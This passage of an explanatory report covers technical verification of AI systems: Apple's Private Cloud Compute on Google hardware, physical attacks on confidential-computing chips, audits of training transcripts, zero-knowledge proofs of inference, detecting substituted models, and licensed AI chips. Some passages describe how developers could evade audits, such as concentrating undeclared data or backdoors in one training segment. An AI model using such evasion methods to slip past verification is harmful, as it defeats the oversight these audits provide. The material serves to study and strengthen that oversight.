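The result was nearly guaranteed, since the researchers approved the dishonest program themselves. They did not test Apple's servers and do not accuse Apple of doing this. PCC would also make it harder to do. Anything a server stores becomes unreadable at the next restart, so a program designed to keep pictures would need a way to send them out, and outsiders can look for one in the published software. But the demonstration does show how much depends on the approval. Apple could gain from approving a dishonest program, because raw photographs with certified origins would be valuable training data, though nothing suggests that it has done so.

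### The move to Google's data centres

In June 2026 Apple extended PCC beyond its own data centers, and the most demanding tasks now run on Google Cloud. Apple had used technology from Google's Gemini models to build its new models. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware: NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs), Intel processors with a protection called TDX, and Google's Titan security chip.

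TDX isolates a *virtual machine*, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others, from the software that Google uses to run the host. According to NVIDIA, its Blackwell GPUs run the model in a confidential mode of their own. Titan helps ensure that the machine starts with the right firmware, according to Google's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026). Apple and Google built open-source software for the host machines so that outsiders could inspect that layer too.

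Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) concludes that the move "does not transfer trust to Google Cloud", because Apple still controls the software. This is fair about the software, since Apple's devices accept only releases Apple has approved, but wrong about the hardware. Users of the original service relied on Apple's chips in Apple's buildings. Users whose requests go to Google Cloud also rely on Intel and NVIDIA to have designed their protections correctly, on Google to have done the same with Titan, and on Google's guards and technicians to keep strangers away from the machines.

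Apple took precautions against its new partners. It keeps an append-only ledger of every piece of Google hardware in the PCC fleet, so that nobody can add a machine unnoticed. For components that could leak user data, attestation must rely on chips from at least two independent vendors, so a forger would have to defeat both. Husain and Nguyen accept that this may make a physical attack by one company harder, but point out that it does not protect against a bad program that Apple itself has approved. Apple also said the protections would reach full strength only gradually over the summer, so people who used the preview relied on an unfinished version.

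### Attacks by people who can touch the machine

Academics had just shown that several of these commercial protections fail against someone with physical access to the server. In September 2025, KU Leuven announced Battering RAM, an attack on Intel and AMD servers that its researchers developed with the University of Birmingham. Their equipment cost less than €50. KU Leuven warned that maintenance staff or a government could carry out such an attack without leaving a trace.

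A month later, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack that works on newer servers. It defeats Intel's TDX and AMD's equivalent. SecurityWeek reported that it also breaks the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs, which depends on those two. According to the blog post on private AI clouds, the hardware for attacks of this kind costs under $1,000.

The failed assumption was that encrypted memory stays secret from someone with physical access to the machine. The damage can spread beyond one machine, because an attacker may be able to extract the key that signs attestations. With that key, the attacker can produce a valid statement that an unprotected server is protected. A customer who checked only that statement would send data to the attacker.

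#### What the chipmakers exclude

Intel (2025) replied that such attacks were outside the protection it offered, as it had said in 2021, and that it did not plan to list them in the standard public catalogue of vulnerabilities. Intel held the same position a month later in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan a fix either, for the same reason.

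Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against." The chipmakers can fairly answer that they had publicly excluded physical attacks from what their products protect against, but customers buy these products to keep data from the company that runs the server, which has physical access to it. The TEE.fail attack also requires control of the machine's operating system, which would stop many intruders but not a cloud company that installs the operating system itself.

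#### Partial fixes

As extra protection against attacks like Battering RAM, Intel suggests an optional mode on some recent processors that attaches a check value to data in memory and can detect tampering. The mode takes up space otherwise used to correct memory errors, so it makes the server less reliable, as Intel (2026) acknowledges in *Intel Architecture Memory Protections for Confidential Computing*. The researchers told SecurityWeek that no software update can fix the weakness behind Battering RAM.

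Flaws in a chip's security software are easier to repair. Google's engineers reviewed Intel's TDX and found five flaws, one of which would have let a dishonest operator read everything in a supposedly protected virtual machine. Intel fixed them in a new version, according to the trade publication CRN.

Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust hardware fix for the physical attacks and proposes proving who guards the machine instead. An organisation such as a bank or cloud company signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns, and the customer compares that identifier with the one in the attestation. An attacker who has broken into a server at home cannot pass it off as the bank's, even with a stolen attestation key, because the key is tied to a different processor. The check adds about five milliseconds. Intel has a similar scheme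 for its own chips, and Apple's ledger of Google hardware seems to serve much the same purpose.

Sakurai's scheme explicitly does not cover attackers who can get at the organisation's own machines. A corrupt technician in the bank's data centre could therefore still attack a server that has a valid certificate. If somebody discovered the attack, the customer would know which organisation to blame.

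None of these attacks was on Apple's own chips, and Apple, unlike Intel and AMD, planned for an attacker with physical access to a server. Before Apple seals each of its servers, it takes detailed images of the components and then activates a switch that reveals tampering. Several teams check the machine again when it reaches the data centre, while an observer from outside Apple watches. These measures make an attack on many servers expensive and likely to be discovered. The random choice of servers also limits what an attacker can get from any one of them. Apple doesn't claim that a skilled attacker could never get data out of a single machine.

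The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes confidential computing as a useful extra layer that makes attacks by the host harder, but warns that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications.

### What still depends on people

PCC removes the easiest ways for an Apple employee to read a request, such as opening a log or connecting to a server during an outage. An employee who still wanted to read one would have to tamper with hardware or get a harmful change into a signed release. Guards, inspections and colleagues' reviews make both harder, and anyone caught risks dismissal or prosecution. Apple cannot dismiss the technicians in Google's data centres, so it has to rely on its contract with Google and on Google to discipline them.

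Somebody also has to read the published software, and the bounties give researchers a reason to do so. Apple allows itself up to 90 days after logging a release to publish the program, so some software could handle requests before any outsider has examined it. A website's owner can recognise a false certificate from its log entry, but a reader can learn nothing from a hash in Apple's log without analysing the program behind it.

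Google's service, Private AI Compute, resembles PCC in most respects but relies more on a hired reviewer. Google runs its models on chips it designed, admits only attested software and says that administrators cannot access the workloads. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed selected parts of the service, including the relay that hides users' addresses and the handling of crash records. A hired reviewer can see code that the public cannot, but only the parts and the version that the contract covers. Apple lets anyone inspect any release, but nobody is required to do so. Google had published no source code for its service by late 2025, according to the blog post on private AI clouds, which ranked Apple's system as the furthest along.

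Apple decides what future versions of the Private Cloud Compute software do, and phones would accept a version that stored users' requests as long as Apple had signed and logged it. Apple could also change the phone's own checks in an ordinary update. Researchers might discover either change, and Apple would then face angry customers, lawsuits and perhaps regulators. Those consequences are a serious threat to a company that advertises its privacy, but they are human enforcement rather than a technical guarantee, and they would come after Apple already had the data.

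If PCC works as described, Apple has no stored requests to hand over under a court order. OpenAI had to produce 20 million of its users' chats in a copyright case brought by the *New York Times*, which it could do because it had stored them. Some information does leave PCC's protected servers. Husain and Nguyen note that for Reference Image, PCC passes sensor identifiers and selected details about a photograph to Apple, and a court could demand whatever Apple keeps of those.

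A government could also order Apple to write a new version of the software that retains users' requests. The log would show that the software had changed, but not that a government had ordered the change. Apple would have the key needed to comply, so users' privacy would depend on what the law allows the government to demand and how hard Apple was willing to fight the order.

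## Cryptographic commitments to training data, weights and outputs

An AI developer might tell an inspector that it trained a model only on licensed books and now uses that model to answer customers. The inspector cannot confirm either claim by looking at the weights, which contain no record of their origin. Attestation like Apple's can show which program a server is running, but not how the developer trained the model.

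If the developer committed to its data, weights and outputs at the time, the inspector can test both claims against those commitments. The hard part is designing a test that takes much less computation than retraining the model.

### Snapshots on the chips

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system for governments to enforce rules on large training runs, at home or under a treaty. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers spread its weights over many. Software built into the chips would occasionally freeze a chip, hash the weights in its memory and store the hash. The timing would be random, because an owner who knew the schedule could load weights from a permitted model just before each hash. The owner would keep the weights, so the chip's log would not reveal trade secrets.

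The developer would also keep a *training transcript*, made up of the training data in order, the settings, and *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. An inspector who found a hash on a chip would ask for the transcript that led to it, re-run parts of the training, and check that the weights matched. To protect the developer's secrets, the re-run would take place on computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. The developer would hand over only hashes beforehand, and the files it loaded onto these computers would have to match them.

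Shavit also estimated how many inspectors would be needed. If the world had 10 million AI chips, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of catching a forbidden training run of 10²⁵ operations within a month of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. Larger runs are easier to catch because they occupy more chips.

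The scheme needs a register of who owns every chip, because it would not cover hidden chips. It also needs chips that log their weights, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated were one to five years away. Work on the transcript has gone faster, because researchers can test it on ordinary computers.

### Checking a transcript without repeating the training

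Inspectors can't re-run every training run. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) point out that a government that did so would spend as much on computing as all the developers combined. Their protocol instead combines a few re-runs with tests that cover the whole training transcript and need little computing.

It begins by taking away the developer's freedom to choose the order of the data. Earlier researchers had shown that a cheat could pick starting weights or arrange data so that a false transcript seemed to lead to the right model. Choi and colleagues therefore derive both the starting weights and the data order from a seed,

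s = H(H(d₁), H(d₂), …, H(dₐ), r),

where d₁ to dₐ are the items of training data and r is a short number that the developer picks. Changing one word in one document changes s and shuffles everything into a different order. A developer who replaced some documents in the transcript afterwards would end up with an order that did not match the training.

The cheap test exploits the fact that a model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For a text d and weights W, the researchers calculate

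M(d, W) = average loss on unseen texts − loss on d,

where loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. In an honest transcript, M jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d and then fades. If the developer invented the checkpoint or skipped the data, the jump is missing. Testing 1% of the data this way adds about 1.3% to the cost of training.

The main experiments used GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million parameters (weights). The tests detected transcripts spliced together from two runs, invented checkpoints, and segments where the developer had secretly left out data. They could not detect added data, because the inspector cannot test for a text that nobody has mentioned. Re-running the affected segment revealed the addition, but the inspector must first pick that segment.

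#### The arithmetic of sampling

Suppose that 1% of the segments break the rule and the inspector re-runs n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For n = 300 it is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%.

The length of the run hardly affects the chance of detection. The same 300 checks cover 3% of a run with 10,000 segments and 0.3% of one with 100,000, and the chance is about 95% in both. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer lies only if it expects not to be caught, so a 95% chance of detection could be enough to deter it.

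A developer is less likely to be caught if it puts all the forbidden data in one segment. If there are 10,000 segments, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of finding it. A large addition to one segment changes the weights conspicuously, which shows the inspector where to look, but a modest one may not. Choi and colleagues accept that their protocol misses these modest additions, and therefore many *backdoors*, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour. The protocol also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own data during training, so nobody can fix the order of the data in advance.

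#### What came after 2023

*PoTS* (2025) has an auditor check individual training steps for backdoors by testing how the model's final layer responds to small changes. Each check is three times faster than the training step, but checking every step would still take a third of the training time.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that produces the evidence during training. At every update of the weights, the software adds an entry to a signed, append-only record, with a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It then re-runs 1% of the updates, chosen at random. In tests on models of up to 2 billion parameters, it detected undeclared data with near certainty when the amount inserted was enough to poison a model, according to earlier research. The 2023 tests had low detection rates for the same insertions. Training took at most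 19% longer with the software.

The weak point is the program that signs the record, which runs on the trainer's own machine. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot copy, alter or imitate the program because its code is deliberately hard to read. That is a strong assumption when the trainer is a developer with plenty of money and time. A cryptographic proof could replace the assumption, but it would be slower.

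*ReplayAudit* (2026) used the same approach to check the *fine-tuning* of a larger model, with 7 billion parameters. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts a finished model. The developer seals the records before a random draw selects which steps to check. Training took about 363 seconds, and the audit re-ran 34 steps in about 145 seconds, or two-fifths of the training time. That is a lot for an audit, but the share should fall in longer runs if the number of checks stays the same.

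Re-running also has a loophole that better sampling does not close. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that a developer might submit "training" code that copies finished weights hidden in the data. Re-running this code would reproduce the weights exactly, so an inspector has to read the code as well as run it.

### Proving a calculation without showing it

All these methods require somebody to see the data and weights, or at least to run them on a trusted machine. A *zero-knowledge proof* removes this requirement because it lets a checker confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing the private numbers in it.

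The developer first commits to the weights. Its software, the prover, then rewrites the model's calculation as equations in whole numbers and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. Most of the work in a language model is adding up products, and a method called *sumcheck* verifies these sums in short rounds. In each round the prover sends a small polynomial, and the checker tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the point is chosen from p possibilities, a false polynomial passes with probability at most d/p. With d = 2 and p near 2²⁵⁶, that is practically zero. A sum of 2³⁰ terms, about a billion, takes 30 rounds. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

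Checking such a proof usually takes milliseconds or seconds, but making one is slow. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that the prover has to account for every intermediate value, often using 256-bit numbers, while AI chips are built for 8 or 16 bits. Proving one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the software has to handle the layers one at a time to fit the work on one chip.

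The largest model in the survey has 31 billion parameters. Attestable, a start-up, generates proofs for the model's answers at 53 tokens a second on a single chip (a token is a short piece of text, often a word). noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that, as of August 2026, the system was limited to texts of 16,000 tokens and rounded the numbers in its matrix multiplications to integers. Attestable had also not named its proof system, so outsiders could not judge how hard its proofs would be to forge.

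*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove the training by having the developer prove a test result instead. The auditor chooses a measure, the developer commits to the finished weights, and the auditor then chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The developer proves the model's score without revealing the weights. The proving time does not depend on how long the training lasted. However, the proof covers only the finished model, so a developer that had lied about its training data could still pass.

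| What the proof covers | Largest model | Time to make it | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One pass over 2,048 tokens | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds | Xia and colleagues |
| Answers to users | 31 billion | 53 tokens a second | noze |
| One step of fine-tuning a small add-on to the model | 13 billion | Up to 249 seconds, about 1,000 times as long as the step | Xia and colleagues |
| A score on a 512-token test | 13 billion | 131 seconds, added up from tests of the main operations | Liang and colleagues |
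| One step of full training, for an image model | 10 million | 882 seconds | Liang and colleagues |

Xia and colleagues warn that the hardware and settings differ too much to compare these systems directly, but the gap between the first four rows and the last is still large. No system in this table has proved a step of full training for a model even a hundredth the size of the 13-billion-parameter models. Proving fine-tuning is more practical but still slow. At 249 seconds a step, proving a run of 1,000 steps would take nearly three days on one chip, while the run itself would take about four minutes. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds a step using several chips, and combines the steps into one proof that a laptop can check in about a fifth of a second.

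*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) notes that a proof of training can hide the data but not the training procedure, because the checker has to know which calculation it is checking. Many developers treat that procedure as a trade secret.

### Which model is answering?

A company that sells access to a model has a reason to serve a cheaper one. If the substitute costs a tenth as much to run, using it for 10% of the answers cuts the computing bill by 9%, and no single answer reveals the switch. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) calls this practice *model substitution* and points out that it can also spoil research, since a scientist may unknowingly test the wrong model.

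A zero-knowledge proof with every answer would settle the matter. Cheaper checks look for statistical signs of a substitute.

*API-TAIL* (2026) tests whether a provider has substituted another model for the advertised one, using only the text that a customer receives. It measures how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all their answers together, whereas a substitute produces individual answers that remain surprising under any setting. The data comprise 143,955 responses from 26 honest services and six substitute models. When other tests had to accept the same range of honest settings, they had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

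The check is much more accurate if the provider cooperates. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using numbers generated from a seed. If the provider uses an agreed seed, an auditor with a copy of the model can predict almost exactly which tokens should appear. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) used this to detect models compressed to 4-bit numbers, a common way to save money. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of honest from altered models, the method scored above 0.999 within 300 tokens. It adds no overhead for the provider, but the auditor needs the weights. Outsiders can therefore check openly published models, but the developer of a closed model has to give an auditor access.

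*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that is faster than a full zero-knowledge proof but gives the customer less certainty. The provider commits to all the intermediate values of a calculation and opens only a sample, which the customer checks against a commitment to the weights. For a 7-billion-parameter model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds and checking took about 12, compared with 388 seconds to make a full zero-knowledge proof. The customer also has to download about 3.4 megabytes.

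To check any proof, the customer needs a reference. In *NanoZK* (2026), for example, the customer compares a hash of the weights with the model identity the developer has announced. If the developer updates the model without announcing a new hash, customers have no reference for the new weights.

### When an honest re-run does not match

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each sum rounds back to 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. AI chips add millions of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they process together. *MarginGate* (2026) measured the effect of the number of requests alone and found that it changed between 0.3% and 1.3% of tokens.

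*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) argues that inspectors who rerun a model's computation can usually require an exact match without falsely accusing honest developers, because the differences between runs look random but usually aren't. Accepting approximate matches would leave room for small changes. When Cankaya held the chip type, the software, the model's number format and the number of simultaneous requests constant, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except for one kind of operation that has become rare. A program on an ordinary processor could even predict the exact results of several NVIDIA chips. The provider would need to log only one additional number for each pass through the model, and could no longer blame a mismatch on rounding.

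This reply is convincing for models that answer users, but less so for training. *OVIG* (2026) describes exact replay as difficult to deploy in training systems optimised for speed, and instead limits how much results may differ between honestly run machines. Systems that consult live websites are even harder to check. *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (2026) recommends recording what the website returned and judging the median of several re-runs, because a single re-run may pass a dishonest operator or fail an honest one. Even a good match shows only that the output is plausible, not that the recorded run produced it.

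### A true record may not be a complete one

If inspectors confirm every segment of a developer's published transcript, they know how the developer trained that model. But as Shavit concedes, publishing transcripts would not rule out undisclosed models. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) separates verifying declared work from detecting undeclared work. It assumes that the declared work ran and examines whether an electricity meter can reveal additional work.

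For a single model, it is possible to check that the declared training data are complete. Liu and Sharma's record links each set of weights to the next, from the start of training to the finished model, so training on undeclared data would produce an update that does not match its entry. An inspector can therefore check whether the developer kept a particular document out of the training, which a list of declared documents alone could not show. This check is only as reliable as the sampling and the signing program.

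To check a whole company, an inspector needs evidence from outside the transcripts, which Shavit's chip snapshots were meant to provide. If a hash on a chip matched no transcript, it would reveal an undeclared run, provided that the inspectors knew about the chip.

### Lawful data and safe models

A valid hash of training data doesn't show whether the books in it were pirated or licensed, so someone still has to examine the books and decide whether the developer was allowed to use them.

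Proponents reply that commitments allow such an examination without publishing the data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that training on that data produced those weights. Auditors can later request a calculation on the data and weights and receive the result with a proof. For example, the developer could prove how many documents match a publisher's catalogue, but a court would still have to decide whether using them was legal.

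Safety is harder to reduce to a calculation. Liang and colleagues' method can prove how a model scored on dangerous requests that the auditor chose after the commitment. But a model that does well on those requests can still do badly on others, and they warn that their certificate is not a general guarantee of a model's safety or origin.

### The right to have a commitment opened

Shavit would treat a developer's refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit. But a financial auditor can respond to a refusal by withholding a signature that the company needs, and an AI inspector has no similar leverage unless a law or contract provides it. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on developers' own figures for the computing power used in training, without an independent technical check.

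Shavit argues that responsible companies can start voluntarily by publishing hashes of their transcripts and helping one another verify them. Starting early makes sense because a parliament can later order a company to open a commitment only if the company made one at the time.

The company must also have kept the files. A single checkpoint may take up terabytes, so a developer has an ordinary commercial reason to delete old ones, and a developer hiding a violation could give the same reason. The hash would remain, but nobody can reconstruct a transcript from it, so the inspector would have to rely on whatever penalty the law sets for destroying records.

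## Chips that need an outside licence to run

A developer that destroys its training records may face a penalty, but only after the training is over. Engineers could instead build AI chips that stop working unless an outside authority keeps approving their use. The authority would hold a secret key, and a chip would run only while it had a current licence signed with that key. Researchers call this *offline licensing* because the chip needs no live connection to the authority, and a licence can arrive by email or on a memory stick.

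Whoever signed the chip licences could cut off an AI developer within hours, as browser makers can already do to a careless certificate authority. Nobody currently has that power over AI developers. In April 2026, Ansari found that nobody had manufactured the two leading designs or tested them against physical attacks.

### From signed licence to shutdown

Any such scheme needs a licence, a meter that measures how much work the chip has done, and a way to slow or stop the chip when its allowance runs out, according to O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, sets out the sequence:

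1. The chipmaker puts the regulator's public key into the chip's firmware, the basic software that starts it.
2. The regulator signs a small file containing the chip's identity number, a licence number and an allowance, for example 10¹⁵ clock cycles.
3. The chip checks the signature, checks that the licence is meant for this chip, and checks that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
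4. The chip records the number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the allowance to its meter. It then works normally while the meter runs down.
5. At zero the chip halts and looks for another valid licence. Without one, it does no more computing.

At two billion cycles a second, an allowance of 10¹⁵ cycles lasts just under six days.

The licence has to expire because a "stop" signal would be unreliable. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) points out that the signal might not reach a chip that is offline, shielded and in an unknown place. This later design also fixes the public key in the circuit, where a firmware update cannot replace it. The chip sends a fresh random number with each request, and the licence works only for that number.

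Owners might still hoard licences in case the regulator stopped issuing them. The regulator could respond by sending a chip more licences only after receiving a signed statement from it that it had used up its earlier ones.

### How much computing a licence allows

Suppose that a developer has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a regulator licenses them for 30 days. The most they can do is

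10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × (30 × 86,400) ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Training rarely keeps chips fully busy. At 40% use, the total is about 10²⁵ operations. Above that threshold, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on its developer. The regulator would know the upper limit on the number of operations without relying on the developer's figures. With six-day licences, it would have to sign 50,000 licences in the month, which software could easily do.

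However, the limit applies to the chips, not to any one model. The developer could reach the same total with 5,000 chips in 60 days, or combine the work of several licensed clusters. A meter that counts clock cycles also can't distinguish training a new model from answering customers' questions.

Applying a threshold to a single model requires tracking which computing went into it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a security processor beside each chip attach a signed receipt to every intermediate result, recording how many operations produced it. Other processors add up the receipts as the results move between chips. At the end, the developer could prove that a model took fewer than 10²⁵ operations without revealing the exact number.

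Even a perfect count of computation would be little help in determining its purpose, because the same computation can find a flaw in a bank's software whether the user wants to repair it or break in. The threshold also becomes less useful as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing.

### Building the meter

Ansari compares three designs. In Petrie's 2025 proposal, thousands of small security blocks are spread across the chip. Each one checks licences independently and controls a small but essential function, such as a switch that sends data left or right. If a block has no valid licence, its switch stops and the chip's results become useless. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

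FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a design by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, puts a single *guarantee processor* between the AI chip and the outside world and seals both in an enclosure. The processor can read the data going in and out of the chip and apply rules that authorised parties can update later. If sensors detect a break-in, the enclosure erases the secret keys and may also destroy the chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses.

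Chips such as NVIDIA's H100 already use performance counters to record operations and power consumption. The cheapest option is to add a maximum, set by a licence, to these counters.

| Design | Added cost | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Security blocks | 10,000 blocks of 40,000 transistors take up 0.5% of an H100 | No protective shell, and little room in each block for defences |
| FlexHEG | Encryption takes roughly 3% of an H100's computing power for links between chips, or 11% for memory | One processor and one enclosure to defeat |
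| Adapted counters | Lowest, because most of the hardware exists | Built for finding faults, and accessible through firmware |

The encryption figures are rough estimates from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). FlexHEG also has practical problems that these percentages don't measure. A current AI chip can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape from a box that nothing may enter. Ideally, technicians would never open the box, but AI chips often need repair.

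Ansari suggests adapted counters for regulation within a country, where cloud companies mostly cooperate, and FlexHEG for agreements between countries. Ansari rates on-chip metering as a whole "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but has no working prototype. This may be slightly harsh on FlexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) describes work on a demonstration version that would cost less than $5,000 a unit but was not intended to meet the paper's own security requirements.

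Estimates of how long development would take vary with how deeply engineers must change the chip. Petrie thought in 2024 that a firmware version could be ready within a year. Petrie and Aarne estimate two to four years to add FlexHEG to existing chips, if that proves straightforward. Ansari cites an estimate that mechanisms built into new chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the chips were in use.

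### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident

A licensed chip restricts the person who has it, and that person can take it apart in private. Ansari therefore asks what different owners could do with it.

A company that wants to avoid fees or reporting will mostly look for weaknesses in software. Chips that accept only signed firmware already block much of this, although the H100's protections were designed to separate cloud customers from one another, not to protect against the chip's owner. A well-funded private group could physically attack some chips. States have laboratories that can alter a circuit or work out its whole design, but altering thousands of chips one at a time would be extremely expensive even for them. Ansari considers a flaw planted by a state during design or manufacturing more dangerous, because every chip in the production run would have it.

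Ansari therefore considers it enough if cheating costs companies and private groups more than complying, and if a state's interference leaves traces that inspectors can find. This standard is modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors look for signs that a country has diverted nuclear material.

The evidence supports this lower standard. The FlexHEG proposal describes a "tamper-proof" enclosure, but Petrie and Aarne accept that states can probably defeat the best enclosures now available. The cheap attacks on Intel and AMD servers are further evidence for the lower standard.

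Inspection can work with small samples. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose taking about one finished device in every thousand for extensive testing. If a state had slipped 1,000 altered chips into production, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

For 10,000 altered chips, enough for the training run calculated above, the chance is over 99.99%. The testers would still have to recognise the alteration when they saw it.

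But Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient only for proving how someone has used a chip in the past. For a promise about future use, they want an enclosure that disables the chip when someone breaks in, because an owner who no longer cares about getting caught can remove the lock. A licence is a promise about future use. If the chips were only tamper-evident, a state could openly break the agreement and keep computing, and only the reaction of other states could stop it.

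Self-destruction has risks too. A faulty sensor could ruin an expensive chip, and an enemy who learned to trigger the mechanism remotely could ruin thousands. The FlexHEG proposal would therefore keep the mechanism entirely separate from the guarantee processor, with no way to trigger it from outside.

### Who signs

Petrie argued in 2024 that chipmakers should not decide who gets a licence, because refusing a customer would be bad for business. They could still deliver licences that a regulator had approved. In the firmware version, however, the chipmaker holds the key that signs firmware, and anyone who stole that key, or bribed an employee with access to it, could produce firmware without the licence check.

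One regulator with one key would be an obvious target for thieves and for political pressure. Petrie suggests dividing the power to sign, so that a licence needs signatures from, say, two-thirds of a group of regulators. Dividing it creates a trade-off. If there are n key holders and a licence needs k signatures, someone who wants a forbidden licence has to persuade, coerce or rob k of them. Someone who wants to shut down a chip needs n − k + 1 of them to refuse. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. With five states, the choices include:

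| Signatures needed | States needed to license a forbidden run | Refusals needed to stop a chip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

Aarne and Petrie would use different thresholds for different decisions. A licence from any one of several major states would keep a chip running, so disabling it would require all of them to refuse. This protects owners from a hostile government, but it also lets a single coerced or corrupt signer license a dangerous project. New rules for the chips would need every state's signature. Extending the existing rules would need only a majority, because the rules would expire every few months and every chip would lock if nobody renewed them.

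#### Refusal and double-dealing

Aarne and Petrie worry about a state that secretly finds a way round the locks on its own chips and then refuses to renew the rules. Everyone else's chips would stop while its own kept running. If renewal needs only a majority, no single state has this power, but with only three signers, two could still join forces and make demands of the third.

A state could also publicly sign stricter rules and secretly sign an extension of the old ones for its own data centres. The chips there could not detect that newer rules existed. As one remedy, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's key in a device that numbers everything it signs and cannot produce two conflicting signatures. They leave the details to future research.

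Losing the keys could be as harmful as having them stolen. If someone destroyed every copy, no one could sign another licence, and the chips would stop for good because their public key is fixed. Petrie (2025) recommends keeping backups in several countries or regions, though each backup is another place to steal from. Using different keys for different batches of chips would limit the damage from a theft.

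#### A government that abuses the key

Since each licence applies to a particular chip, a government could refuse licences to a newspaper, a political opponent's company or a foreign hospital without having to seize anything or go to court. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that such a system could be abused in many ways.

Aarne and Petrie's main safeguard is to require the consent of several major states for any new rule. As a backstop, they suggest a *baseline ruleset*, which would guarantee a minimum of computing that nobody could switch off. For example, small clusters might always work, and so might models that the authorities had once approved as safe. The baseline's permanence is also a drawback, because nobody could make owners fix a security flaw in it. They expect a baseline ruleset to be too difficult for the first versions of FlexHEG.

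David Dalrymple, who conceived FlexHEG, originally hoped to avoid this kind of power. His chips would have applied agreed rules automatically and reported to nobody, and no authority would have known who owned them or where they were. Built-in limits on future rules would have prevented governments from adding surveillance later. After studying the idea, he and his co-authors judged that it would be infeasible, at least at first. A chip cannot observe its user's intentions, and nobody could justifiably trust an untested lock without inspecting it, which requires a list of owners and locations.

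Designers could instead leave out the off-switch and use the guarantee processor only to prove how a chip has been used. Governments would then gain no new power to disable chips, but they would need fines, trade restrictions or other pressure to stop a violator.

### The dispute over building it

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues defend enforcement in hardware mainly because punishment doesn't deter everyone. A terrorist group may not care about it, and a powerful state may be able to resist it. Licensing would also make stolen chips useless once their allowance ran out, and it might allow companies to sell chips to customers whom export rules now exclude. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes a more modest case, treating licences that expire as a supplement to export controls that would reduce smuggling without offering perfect security. (Some proposals add a check on the chip's location.)

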